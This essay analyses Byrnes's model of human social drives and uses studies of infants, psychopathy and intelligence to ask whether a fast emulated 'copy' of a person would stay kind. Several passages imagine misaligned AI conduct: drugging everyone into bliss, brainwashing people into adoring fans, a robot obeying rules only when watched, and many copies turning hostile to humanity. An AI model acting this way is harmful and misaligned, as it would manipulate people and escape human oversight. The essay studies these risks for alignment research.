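An agent with Sympathy Reward and no other social drive would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, however they came by it. Byrnes thinks ordinary people feel some of this desire. It gives them a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, for example, and he thinks it contributed to the use of lobotomies. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines a very capable agent strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He also fears that it might instead turn the universe into blissful matter.

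People survive in only one of these two endings. In the formula, a miserable friend has a p of −1, a blissful friend has a p of +1, and a dead friend contributes nothing. An agent moved only by sympathy would therefore prefer killing people to leaving them in misery, but it would prefer making them blissful to either. It would have a reason to kill blissful people only if it wanted to use their matter to make something that could feel even more pleasure.

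If Byrnes is right about the inborn detectors, this last step is harder for a human-like agent. A lump of blissful matter has no face or voice, so the agent would have to reason its way to seeing the lump as someone. It could still do so. Byrnes thinks that general principles, such as preventing suffering in any sentient being, appeal to people largely because of Sympathy Reward, and a principle of maximizing pleasure might appeal to the agent for the same reason. But the heroin drips require no such reasoning, so they seem more likely with an agent like the copy.

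Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is why most people don't drug their friends. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says in effect that if some creatures really disliked the way we were trying to help them, normal people would tell us to try another way. An agent that enjoys Zoe's approval has a reason to ask what she wants, and one that takes pride in being honest and respectful has a reason not to trick her.

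This restraint might not last. The agent might gradually change people's norms, without ever breaking one, until they welcomed the drips. Byrnes argues both sides of this in a dialogue with himself. His optimistic side says that an agent with foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. He also reasons that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without making the agent ruthless. This is a reasonable argument that a good setting exists, but he doesn't know what it is. The pharmacist's own setting is presumably tolerable at human levels of power, but no one has tested it at higher levels.

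Approval Reward has its own dangers. Kevin Simler, Robin Hanson and others think that people mostly seek prestige and deceive themselves about it. Byrnes calls his disagreement with them minor. A person who brings Zoe good news may enjoy Zoe's happiness, as Byrnes thinks, or the prospect of rising in Zoe's esteem, but she brings the news either way. For the copy, though, the difference could be enormous. Byrnes himself warns that a superintelligence seeking admiration might brainwash people into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

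Byrnes answers that people also want to be a certain kind of person. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to get that approval by brainwashing. His own honesty is his example. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he is right. Someone who only wanted to be liked would worry less about the lie and more about the disagreement. This is decent evidence about Byrnes's own motives, but he admits that he may not be typical, and plenty of people do lie and flatter for approval. It also doesn't show whether such pride would survive in an agent that nobody could catch.

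In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes adds that Approval Reward makes people willing to let their goals change. Their considered desires mostly follow what their friends and idols would admire, so the drive doesn't prevent a change of heart that those friends admire. This would explain why, as Bostrom remarked, people seem happy to let their final goals drift. The trait is worrying in the copy if the only companions that think as fast as it does are other copies, because their opinions might soon matter to it more than anyone else's.

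The two hostile rewards don't quite supply a motive to exterminate. Schadenfreude Reward is positive only while the enemy suffers, and a dead enemy doesn't suffer. Provocation Reward requires someone to provoke. A weak agent that can't hurt its enemies might still prefer them dead, since their happiness is painful to it. An agent powerful enough to make its enemies miserable would get more from these two rewards by keeping them alive, which could be worse for them than extinction. The urge to attack an extreme enemy is a more direct reason to kill.

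Anger also fades. Byrnes suggests that it resembles hunger, since a man who knocks down his opponent in a bar fight usually feels satisfied and doesn't keep kicking him for hours. He offered this as low-confidence brainstorming, but it matches common experience. If the copy got over things as the pharmacist does, a grudge that lasted her a week would last the copy about ten minutes of everyone else's time. But the copy could do terrible damage in those ten minutes, before Zoe had time to find out what was wrong and apologize.

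To want everyone dead, the copy would also have to see everyone as an enemy, including its sister. People are usually moved less by news of a distant earthquake than by one person crying in front of them. Byrnes attributes this to the news being several steps removed from the sights and sounds that trigger the reward. If one circuit produces both compassion and spite, hatred of eight billion strangers should be faint for the same reason. But people do hate whole nations, so distance can't be a reliable protection.

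Arousal may matter more than hatred. It multiplies every reward in the formula, kind or hostile, and depends partly on whether someone can affect your life. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared when a four-year-old idolized him. The copy might come to regard most people the way the boy regarded the four-year-old. If arousal (a) fell from 0.5 to 0.005, Zoe's failed exam would lower the copy's reward by 0.004 instead of 0.4, and an enemy's failure would please it just as little. On this model, great power would tend to weaken both love and hatred, leaving indifference. People the copy already loved would be an exception, since Byrnes thinks that strong liking itself raises the stakes of dealing with someone.

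### Why Byrnes would leave out the hostile pair

Byrnes doesn't want to build the pharmacist. He would consider keeping the friend-or-enemy quantity always positive, so that Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward would never arise. He argues that an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims, together with ordinary planning, is reason enough to stop a bully, and wanting the bully to suffer adds nothing useful.

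He worries more that an AI that could never feel spite might be unable to recognize it in others, because he thinks the brain recognizes other people's feelings by using its own. That would be a serious weakness in a machine meant to understand people. He suggests that the AI might need a very small amount of spite, or might need it only during training, and he hopes another method could make it unnecessary.

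Removing spite might also not remove all hostile behaviour. Byrnes thinks Carol may punish Ella without feeling real anger, because she thinks it right to do what an angry person would do. An AI with Approval Reward could likewise punish someone without anger if the people it admired expected it to.

He would also set his proposed AI's detectors to respond to humans but not to animals, and make it unusually keen to find out the truth. It would therefore not be fully human-like, and nobody has ever met a person with only these drives. So we can infer less about it from people's cruelty or decency than we can about the pharmacist's copy. An emulation would already have the hostile pair, and anyone who wanted to remove it would first have to find it in the brain.

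Byrnes expects that a brain-like AGI would lack Approval Reward, one of the drives behind human kindness, unless its programmers wrote it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. He thinks pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules would not be enough, because the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would willingly break them in private.

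### Who counts as a person

Sympathy and approval protect only those the agent sees as people or as something like people. The detectors for faces, voices and touch set the initial boundaries of the moral circle, but *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail even towards a human. We may not think about the person at all. We may attend to something that keeps the detectors from responding, such as a deformity instead of a face, or see the person as a sort of automaton. We may see her as an enemy or as unimportant, or believe that she is doing fine when she isn't.

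Sympathy gives people a motive to ignore others' suffering because it makes that suffering unpleasant to notice. Looking away stops the unpleasantness as effectively as helping does, usually with less effort. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. Someone who finds one piece may pick it up, but someone who finds a dumpster's worth will sit somewhere else. He thinks people sometimes keep paying attention partly because they are proud of being compassionate, and partly because anxious thoughts are hard to put out of mind.

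The copy could be unusually tempted to avoid thinking about suffering, because it could read about every famine and hospital ward on Earth and would have nearly three years of subjective time each day to dwell on them. But it could also do something about them, which most people who avoid thinking about suffering cannot, and there is less reason to avoid thinking about a problem that is easy to fix.

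People can also extend care too widely. Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, who in Byrnes's opinion was wasting his effort when he tried to help LaMDA, a Google language model. Byrnes also speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, realistic images in the Near East seemed alive to adults and triggered their social instincts. In Mesopotamia, people fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other statues.

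Feeding a statue is harmless enough, but too wide a circle of care could be dangerous in a powerful agent, because people tend to become hostile to anyone who hurts those they care about. If the copy came to care about insects as much as it cared about people, it would see humans killing its friends in enormous numbers, and its care for insects could make it more hostile towards humans.

People show no kindness to microbes, and on Byrnes's account the difference that matters, as with Eden's pigs, is species rather than intelligence. A newborn baby is far less capable than its mother, but it sets off nearly all the detectors that trigger her social drives. Some fear that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above microbes. If Byrnes is right, that comparison is a good reason to fear an AI if it lacks such detectors, but not if it has them.

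The copy's detectors might still fail, because they evolved for people who live at the same speed. At a thousand times normal speed, a voice at 200 vibrations a second would reach the copy as one vibration every five seconds, far too low to hear as a voice. Walking people would seem almost motionless. The copy could watch sped-up recordings and would still have its memories, but live humans would no longer trigger some of the inborn reactions that make people seem like people.

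### Why evolution might favour both care and hostility

Byrnes's model describes a mechanism and needs a separate explanation of why natural selection would have produced it. The psychologist Paul Gilbert gives a fairly standard explanation for the part that produces kindness in Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*. Animals that have few offspring must look after them, so they evolved ways of noticing an infant's distress and working out what it needs. The same mechanisms later came to support other social behaviour, including care for friends, allies and even strangers. A commenter in *What’s your take on why Approval Reward was selected for* suggests that Approval Reward evolved because human life consists largely of repeated dealings with the same people, so a good reputation is an advantage.

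Neither explanation deals much with hostility towards outsiders. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles addressed this in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Parochial altruism is generosity within one's own group combined with hostility to other groups. In Choi and Bowles's computer simulation, the two traits could evolve together.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose one group of 100 people has 60 generous members and another has 10. Generous people leave fewer descendants, so their number in each group falls by a tenth every generation. If the groups live in peace, the total drops from 70 to 63. Suppose instead that they fight, and the winner's descendants fill both territories. If the more generous group wins, there will be 108 generous people, and if it loses there will be 18. At even odds the average is still 63, so war alone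 doesn't help generosity spread. But people who make sacrifices for each other may well fight better. Once the more generous group's chance of winning exceeds about 58%, the average is above 70 and generosity spreads. This only happens if the groups are hostile enough to fight, and hostile people in the winning group also leave more descendants.

If human kindness evolved partly in this way, our hostility is connected to it rather than a separate defect. But we can't infer what triggers a drive today from how it evolved, and a generous person doesn't need a war to be generous. A process that rewards the winners of wars also gives no advantage to anyone who wants both sides dead.

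The danger to humanity depends on how the copy divides "us" from "them". A single new copy of the pharmacist would have only the people she knew as its group. A million copies living together at the same speed might start to see themselves as a group and ordinary humans as outsiders. Normal human loyalty could then make them hostile to all of humanity, especially if the two groups were competing for something. Ordinary social drives seem more likely to lead to a wish for human extinction in this way than through one individual's hatred.

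### How well established the model is

Byrnes considers the division of the brain into a learning part and an inborn part rock-solid, but he calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. He has revised the account repeatedly, and according to a note on the earlier post *Valence series 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, very little of that post is still worth reading.

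Some of the evidence comes from rodents. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes says studies have clearly established that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can drive inborn social reactions. He also cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they were friendly with. This result fits a switch between friend and enemy, though he points out that a rat may simply like the sound of another rat's happy squeak. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to make an enemy suffer, so the spiteful half of the circuit has less support than the kind half.

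Psychological experiments may not settle the matter. When a reader suggested several, Byrnes replied that he could explain almost any result. If people with more stage fright looked at the audience more, he could say that looking causes the fright, and if they looked less, he could say that they were looking away to avoid the fright. Neither result would therefore support his theory. He has more hope for tracing the neurons directly.

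Byrnes acknowledges that his list of four rewards is incomplete. Love, play, loneliness and the wish to be feared probably have circuits of their own. In a reply to a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, he attributes the pursuit of prestige mainly to Approval Reward and the pursuit of dominance mainly to the wish to be feared. Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm (2023), in *Pride*, similarly distinguish a kind of pride that helps people win prestige from one that helps them dominate others through aggression and coercion. An agent with all the human drives would therefore have a motive to rule people, which the four rewards leave out, though it would need living subjects to satisfy that motive.

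A deeper objection is that people might learn to care about others instead of being born to. One reader of *Social drives 2* thought she had never turned her distress at other people's pain into concern for them, partly because she grew up among unsympathetic children. Byrnes prefers to explain such differences by the strength of people's inborn drives, because studies of heredity suggest that genes account for much of the variation in personality within a culture. He adds that genes may work partly through experience, by making some people more likely to have certain experiences. He also argues that a lasting concern for others needs some inborn reward to maintain it, since people stop wanting things that no longer bring reward.

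That argument doesn't show that the reward has to be social. A child might learn that kind people get more help, invitations and food, and stay kind as long as this is true. The difference would hardly matter for the pharmacist, because kindness will probably keep bringing her these benefits for the rest of her life. It would matter a great deal for her copy, which needs nothing from most people. If her kindness depends on these benefits, the copy could in about a week live through twenty years without them, and have plenty of time to unlearn it.

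## Studies of children, and of people who lack concern for others

Young children have had little time to learn how kindness benefits them, so studying them can help show whether the pharmacist's kindness depends on its benefits. Concern for others could come from growing intelligence, inborn drives, upbringing or a mixture of these. If it comes from intelligence, the copy should become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. If it comes from inborn drives, the copy already has them because it has the pharmacist's brain. The copy also has the memories and habits from her upbringing, but habits may wear off faster than drives.

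### Whether babies prefer helpers

The psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom put on a puppet show for babies in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). A wooden shape with large eyes tried to climb a hill and failed. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. Each baby could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper, as did all 12 six-month-olds. If babies chose at random, all 12 would choose the helper in about one of every 4,000 such experiments.

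Other laboratories have struggled to repeat this. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin and showed an animated version to 32 slightly older infants. Exactly 16 reached for the helper. In 2024 ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories at once, published results from 37 laboratories. They tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, but could use the results of only 567. Among those who saw the helper, 49.34% chose it, which is about what guessing would give. Some infants instead saw a comparison version with a lifeless object on the hill, and about 56% of them preferred the character that pushed it up, which wasn't reliably different from chance either.

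Hamlin and other researchers discuss this result in McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They say it is hard to tell whether babies lack the preference, the method failed to detect it, or something else, such as the pandemic, interfered. All the laboratories used the same method, so a flaw in it would have affected them all.

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, got a much clearer result using a different scene and a different measure. A toy bear drops its ball, and one rabbit rolls it back while another runs off with it. The researchers showed this to 24 babies over a video call, and 22 then looked longer at the helpful rabbit. The average was about 10 seconds for the helpful rabbit and 6.6 for the other. But when one of the rabbits acted out of character once in five times,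 only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful one. Woo and colleagues also point to analyses that pool many experiments, including failed ones, and still find an overall preference for helpers. Those averages may be too high, since small studies that find nothing often stay unpublished.

Even newborns may tell helping from hindering. In 2025, Geraci, Surian and colleagues tested five-day-old babies for *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. They showed the babies two looping films of grey balls side by side. In one, a ball pushed another up a slope it seemed to be trying to climb, and in the other, it pushed the climber down. Fourteen of 18 babies looked longer at the helping. Only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push when the pushed ball never moved by itself and so didn't seem to be getting help. The team repeated the helping experiment with 18 more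 newborns, and again 14 looked longer at the helping. The samples are small, but five days is hardly enough time to learn the difference from experience.

A preference for helpers would not show that babies care about anyone, though, because a completely selfish baby would also benefit from staying near helpful people. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, found that infants take helping as a sign that two characters have a relationship, rather than as a sign that the helper is kind in general. A baby depends on others, so knowing who looks after whom is useful to it whether or not it cares about anyone. We would therefore learn little about the copy from the puppet shows even if every laboratory had got the same result.

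### Toddlers who help without a reward

Toddlers' helping is better evidence, because the child has to go to some trouble for another person. *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) reports an experiment in which 24 children aged 18 months watched a man they had just met run into ten kinds of difficulty, such as dropping a marker he couldn't reach or walking into the closed doors of a cabinet with an armful of magazines. Each task had a control version in which he didn't need help. In the marker task, for instance, he threw the marker down on purpose. In six of the ten tasks, the children helped more often when he really had a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They helped after about five seconds on average, usually before he looked at them or said anything, and he gave them no reward or praise.

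The control version rules out the possibility that toddlers simply like handing things to people. Upbringing is harder to rule out. Warneken and Tomasello argue that children of this age have had little spoken encouragement to help, and that many of the tasks were new to them. But by 18 months, a child has already been smiled at many times for handing things over. Their review, *The roots of human altruism* (2009), has a stronger argument, which is that rewarding toddlers for helping makes them less inclined to help. That would be strange if they had been helping for the reward. This finding is encouraging for the copy, which may get little thanks for what it does. The review adds that toddlers very likely don't think about reputation or getting something back, as older children and adults do. A toddler might still enjoy seeing a stranger look pleased, as Byrnes's Approval Reward would predict,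 and it would be difficult to design an experiment in which no child could hope for that.

Three young chimpanzees took the same tests with a keeper they knew well. All three fetched things she was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with the other problems, perhaps because they couldn't work out what she wanted. *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) later found that chimpanzees living in semi-free conditions helped an unfamiliar human about as much as human infants did, with or without a reward. So helping doesn't seem to require human intelligence or moral teaching, although intelligence lets children recognize more situations where someone needs help. Chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups, so we shouldn't infer too much from their helpfulness.

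The psychologist Richard Tremblay followed large groups of Canadian children and found that physical aggression is most common at around two or three, then declines in most of them. Toddlers do little damage because they are small. *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* reviews earlier work finding that by three, children also punish those who behave badly, as much on someone else's behalf as on their own. The inborn drives therefore seem to include both care and hostility, and most children learn over several years to control the hostility. The pharmacist learned this self-control among people who could stop her, and it isn't obvious how much it depends on that.

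### Whether better reasoning makes people behave better

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that children become moral largely by learning to reason. Starting in the 1950s, he asked boys about invented dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, because the druggist charges ten times what it costs to make. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, but he cared less about the boys' answers than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages. At the first stage a child thinks about punishment, and at the second about what he would get in return. A person at the third stage wants the people around him to think he is good, and at the fourth he wants to uphold the law. At the fifth he appeals to rights and agreements that a fair society would accept, and at the sixth to universal principles.

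Kohlberg believed that abstract thinking was necessary for the later stages but did not guarantee them. *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), which he wrote with Anne Colby and two other colleagues, followed 58 boys for twenty years. The boys generally moved up one stage at a time, and few reached the fifth. A stage describes how someone argues rather than what he concludes, and people at any stage can argue for or against Heinz stealing the drug. So even if the copy's intelligence carried it to the highest stage, it might not behave better than the pharmacist, because it could argue from universal principles to a terrible conclusion.

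Moral reasoning also predicts conduct rather weakly. *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (Augusto Blasi, 1980) reviewed about 75 studies, most of which reported some connection between the two. Psychologists often put the correlation at about 0.3. Squaring that gives the share of the variation in conduct that goes with variation in moral reasoning, which is roughly 9%. Even this may overstate the effect of reasoning, because children from calmer homes might both reason better and behave better.

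Professional ethicists reason about morality for a living, so they offer a test of whether moral reflection improves behaviour. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American professors what they thought about various moral questions and what they did. About 60% of the ethicists said it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were not detectably less likely to say they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. They also did about as well as everyone else on the other behaviour in the study, such as voting and answering students' emails. If years of moral reflection do so little for ethicists, there is no strong reason to expect thousands of years of it to make the copy kinder, though it may not make the copy crueller either.

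Elliot Turiel, who had been Kohlberg's student, thought Kohlberg had underestimated young children. Turiel and his colleagues asked children whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. Children of about four usually say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Turiel calls the first kind of rule conventional and the second moral, and he thinks children learn the difference partly by seeing that hitting hurts.

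This distinction matters for an agent that nobody can punish. If the pharmacist regarded "don't kill people" as she regards the hospital's dress code, her copy would have no reason to follow the rule once the hospital had no authority over the copy. Even small children don't seem to regard the rule that way. But adults are less consistent than Turiel's theory suggests. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) asked people about a ship's officer who whips a sailor. Many more people judged the whipping acceptable if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was legal and normal, than if it happened today. People's objections to harm therefore depend somewhat on what their society allows, and a large group of copies would be a society of its own.

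### People who know the rules and don't care

Psychopathy is the closest thing we have to an experiment that weakens concern for others but leaves intelligence normal. Researchers usually measure it with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist. An interviewer who has also read the person's file scores twenty items, such as callousness, lying and lack of remorse, from 0 to 2. North American researchers commonly count a total of 30 or more as psychopathy. The score has little connection with intelligence, which suggests that ordinary intelligence is not enough to produce concern for others.

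Some psychologists thought that people with psychopathy might not understand morality properly. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), James Blair gave Turiel's questions to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopathic group distinguished much less between moral and conventional rules. Oddly, they treated conventional offences as seriously as moral ones, saying that conventional offences would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected they answered this way to look reformed. He concluded that they had never learned to link wrongdoing with a victim's distress, and so couldn't see what made hitting someone different from talking in class.

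But a patient who hopes for release has good reason to condemn every act, whether or not he sees the difference between the two kinds. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of the test that made them sort the acts into the two kinds, so condemning everything no longer helped. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Some components of psychopathy did, as did intelligence, so the question remains open. Still, this larger and better-designed study supports the view that most people with psychopathy can tell what is morally wrong but are less moved by it. The copy will certainly know what is wrong, so its safety depends on whether it continues to care.

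Psychopathy doesn't isolate the effect of low concern for others, though, because people with the condition also tend to be fearless and impulsive. They may do more harm partly because they worry less about getting caught. In the toy model, they may have a low w (their concern for others) and also take too little notice of c (the cost and risk to themselves). The checklist also includes a criminal record among its items, which guarantees some connection between psychopathy and crime. Researchers mostly find their subjects in prison, so they know much less about callous people who have stayed out of trouble.

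### Why some people lack concern

Twins offer a way to separate genes from upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, a simple estimate of the share of the differences due to genes is

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. With invented correlations of 0.7 and 0.4, h² is 0.6, so genes would account for 60% of the differences. The home the twins share would account for r₁ − h², or 10%, and the rest would come from separate experiences and errors of measurement.

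Essi Viding and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for Substantial Genetic Risk for Psychopathy in 7-Year-Olds*, studied nearly 3,700 pairs of British twins. They estimated that genes accounted for 67% of the difference between the average child and children whose teachers rated them as extremely callous and unemotional. The home the twins shared seemed to account for almost none of it. Antisocial behaviour was also far more heritable in children who were callous (81%) than in those who weren't (30%). So children seem to misbehave for different reasons, with upbringing mattering more for those who have normal concern for others.

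Upbringing can still make a difference to callous children. Heritability measures how much of the difference among children raised in the usual range of homes is due to genes, and an unusually good home might still help. In *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (2016), Luke Hyde and colleagues studied 561 adoptive families. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous on average, even though they had little or no contact with those mothers. But this inherited risk had less effect when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise and encouragement. Inborn drives appear to determine how easily a child comes to care about others, and parents can partly make up for weak ones.

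The prevalence of psychopathy should worry anyone planning to copy many different people. Jeremy Coid and colleagues (2009) estimated from a British household survey that about 0.6% of adults have psychopathy. The estimate rests on a handful of cases, but if it is roughly right, copies of a million randomly chosen people would include about 6,000 with psychopathy. Screening would catch some of them, but a clever person with nothing on his record and a good reason to want to be copied would be harder to catch.

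Brain damage can have a similar effect without any inherited risk. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues, 1999) describes two young adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who turned out well, yet they lied, stole, neglected their own children and showed little guilt. They reasoned about Kohlberg's moral dilemmas at the level of young children. People who suffer similar damage as adults often make terrible decisions too, but they can usually still explain what is right and wrong. The prefrontal cortex may therefore be necessary for learning morality as well as for acting on it.

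Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and researchers noticed both people because they behaved badly. Someone with the same injury who led a quiet life might never have seen a neurologist. But the cases do show that a person with normal intelligence and a good home can still lack normal concern for others. They also make Bostrom's warning about faulty copying more concrete. An emulation of the pharmacist with a small error in the wrong part of the prefrontal cortex might remember everything she knew, score as well as she did on an intelligence test, and not care what happened to her patients. Her adult knowledge of right and wrong would probably survive, so asking the emulation moral questions might not reveal the fault.

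### The harm that callous people do

People with little concern for others do more harm than most. *Psychopathy and Recidivism* (James Hemphill, Robert Hare and Stephen Wong, 1998) pooled studies of released prisoners and found that, in the first year, those with psychopathy were about three times as likely as the others to commit another offence, and about four times as likely to commit a violent one. The fearlessness and the circular checklist may explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

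When people who lack concern for others do harm, it is usually for some ordinary gain. *In Cold Blood* (Woodworth and Porter, 2002) examined the files of 125 men in Canadian prisons for homicide. It classed 93% of the killings by men with psychopathy as mainly instrumental, meaning done deliberately to get something such as money, sex or revenge, compared with 48% of the killings by the other men. Most of the other men's remaining killings happened in a rage or a fight. So normal social emotions are behind many killings too, and the men with psychopathy were, if anything, less likely to kill in anger.

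That fits Byrnes's formula fairly well, since low arousal weakens spite as well as sympathy. Some people with psychopathy do enjoy cruelty, which the formula would explain less easily. But hating all of humanity requires a strong interest in other people, which many people with psychopathy seem to lack. Hare's checklist also includes a lack of realistic long-term goals, and people with that trait are unlikely to devote their lives to any cause, including human extinction.

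So a wish for everyone to die is not the typical result of weak concern. The evidence is less reassuring about killing as a means to something else. Every person with psychopathy whom researchers have studied resembles the weak indifferent agent in the toy model. None of them could have gained by killing everyone, or survived without other people's work. Their behaviour is evidence that w can fall to about zero without turning into hatred, but we can't infer from it what they would do if they no longer needed humanity and it were merely in their way.

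## Comparisons across people: whether the more intelligent do more harm

The pharmacist's copy would be far more intelligent than the pharmacist, so it would be useful to know whether people do more or less harm as intelligence rises. Researchers can't make one person much more intelligent and see how she changes, so they compare people who already differ in intelligence. They have looked mostly at convictions for violence, cooperation in games, and callous or manipulative personalities.

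### Violent crime among Swedish men

Sweden conscripted its young men until 2007 and gave nearly all of them an intelligence test at about 18. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) matched the test records with the national register of convictions for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. They identified the men convicted by 2009 of assault, robbery, threats, homicide or another violent offence, excluding sexual offences.

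The test scored each man from 1 to 9, with an average of 5. Among the men who had a brother in the data, those convicted of a violent crime averaged 3.8 and the rest averaged 5.2. Men convicted of homicide averaged 3.6. Convictions became rarer all the way up the scale, so the pattern isn't just due to men with very low scores.

Frisell and colleagues report the trend as a coefficient of −0.19 per point. About 6.6% of the men with a full brother in the data had a conviction. Combining that rate with the coefficient gives a rough estimate of 5.7% for men who scored 5 and 2.5% for men who scored 7.

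Bad homes could cause both low scores and violence. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size hardly changed the coefficient, but those are crude measures of a home. A better test is to compare brothers who grew up together, because a bad home they shared can't explain why the brighter brother has the cleaner record. In 119,195 pairs of full brothers, the coefficient shrank from −0.19 to −0.10. Part of that drop comes from errors in the test, which matter more when two scores are close together, as brothers' scores tend to be. But errors alone should have reduced the coefficient only to between −0.14 and −0.17, so something brothers share probably explains part of the link. With a coefficient of −0.10, going from a score of 5 to 7 would lower the rate from 5.7% to about 3.7%.

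Comparing siblings can make a link disappear altogether. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, which used records of more than 650,000 people in Finland, found that each extra $15,000 of family income went with a 23% lower risk of arrest for violent crime. But siblings who had experienced different family incomes did not differ in risk. The link with intelligence did not disappear when Frisell and colleagues compared brothers, but the brothers might also differ in impulsiveness, which the researchers could not separate from intelligence.

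They also point out that cleverer offenders may be harder to identify and may do better under interrogation. For this to explain the whole difference between brothers, a man who scored 7 would have to be about a third less likely to be convicted than an equally violent man who scored 5. That is possible, but earlier researchers found a similar link when they asked people which offences they had committed, so differences in who gets caught probably don't explain all of it.

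The link is weak in any case, with a correlation of about −0.18 before any comparison of brothers. Even a correlation of −0.2 would account for only 4% of the variation in who has a conviction. The correlation can be this small even if the conviction rate halves as intelligence rises, because most men at every level of intelligence have no conviction.

For the copy, the reason for the link matters more than its size. Brighter boys tend to do better at school, so they may have more to lose by going to prison, and they may be better at foreseeing that outcome. In the toy model, they would face a higher c (the cost and risk to themselves) or take more notice of it. For the copy, c is close to zero, so this benefit of intelligence would not carry over. If brighter men are instead less violent because they understand other people's suffering better, the benefit might carry over, but court records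 can't show which explanation is right.

### Groups that learn to cooperate

Experiments with games can separate kindness from calculation somewhat better. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students at the University of Warwick a reasoning test, then sorted many of them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them how the groups were chosen. The various versions of the experiment had 792 participants in total.

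The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, and when a game ended the players moved on to new partners.

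The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups behaved alike over the first five games. The gap then grew until the higher-scoring groups were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the lower-scoring groups about 40%. Greater kindness alone probably doesn't explain this, because kinder students should have cooperated more from the start. Students in both kinds of group were also about equally likely to agree afterwards that they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

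The results of a shorter game also suggest calculation. When the chance of another round was only 50%, the brighter groups mostly failed to cooperate, although cooperation did rise in one session. A kind person has as much reason to be kind in a short game as in a long one, but the strategic reasons to cooperate are weaker. Suppose a player must choose between always defecting and cooperating until her partner defects. Her expected points are as follows:

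| | 75% chance of another round (4 rounds on average) | 50% chance (2 rounds on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 192 | 96 |
| She defects, and her partner cooperates until she does | 125 | 75 |
| She cooperates until her partner, who always defects, does so | 87 | 37 |
| Both always defect | 100 | 50 |

In the longer game, she gains 67 points by cooperating if her partner is willing to cooperate, and loses 13 if not. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if she thinks the chance that her partner is willing is above about 16%. In the shorter game she gains only 21 points, so the chance has to be above 38%.

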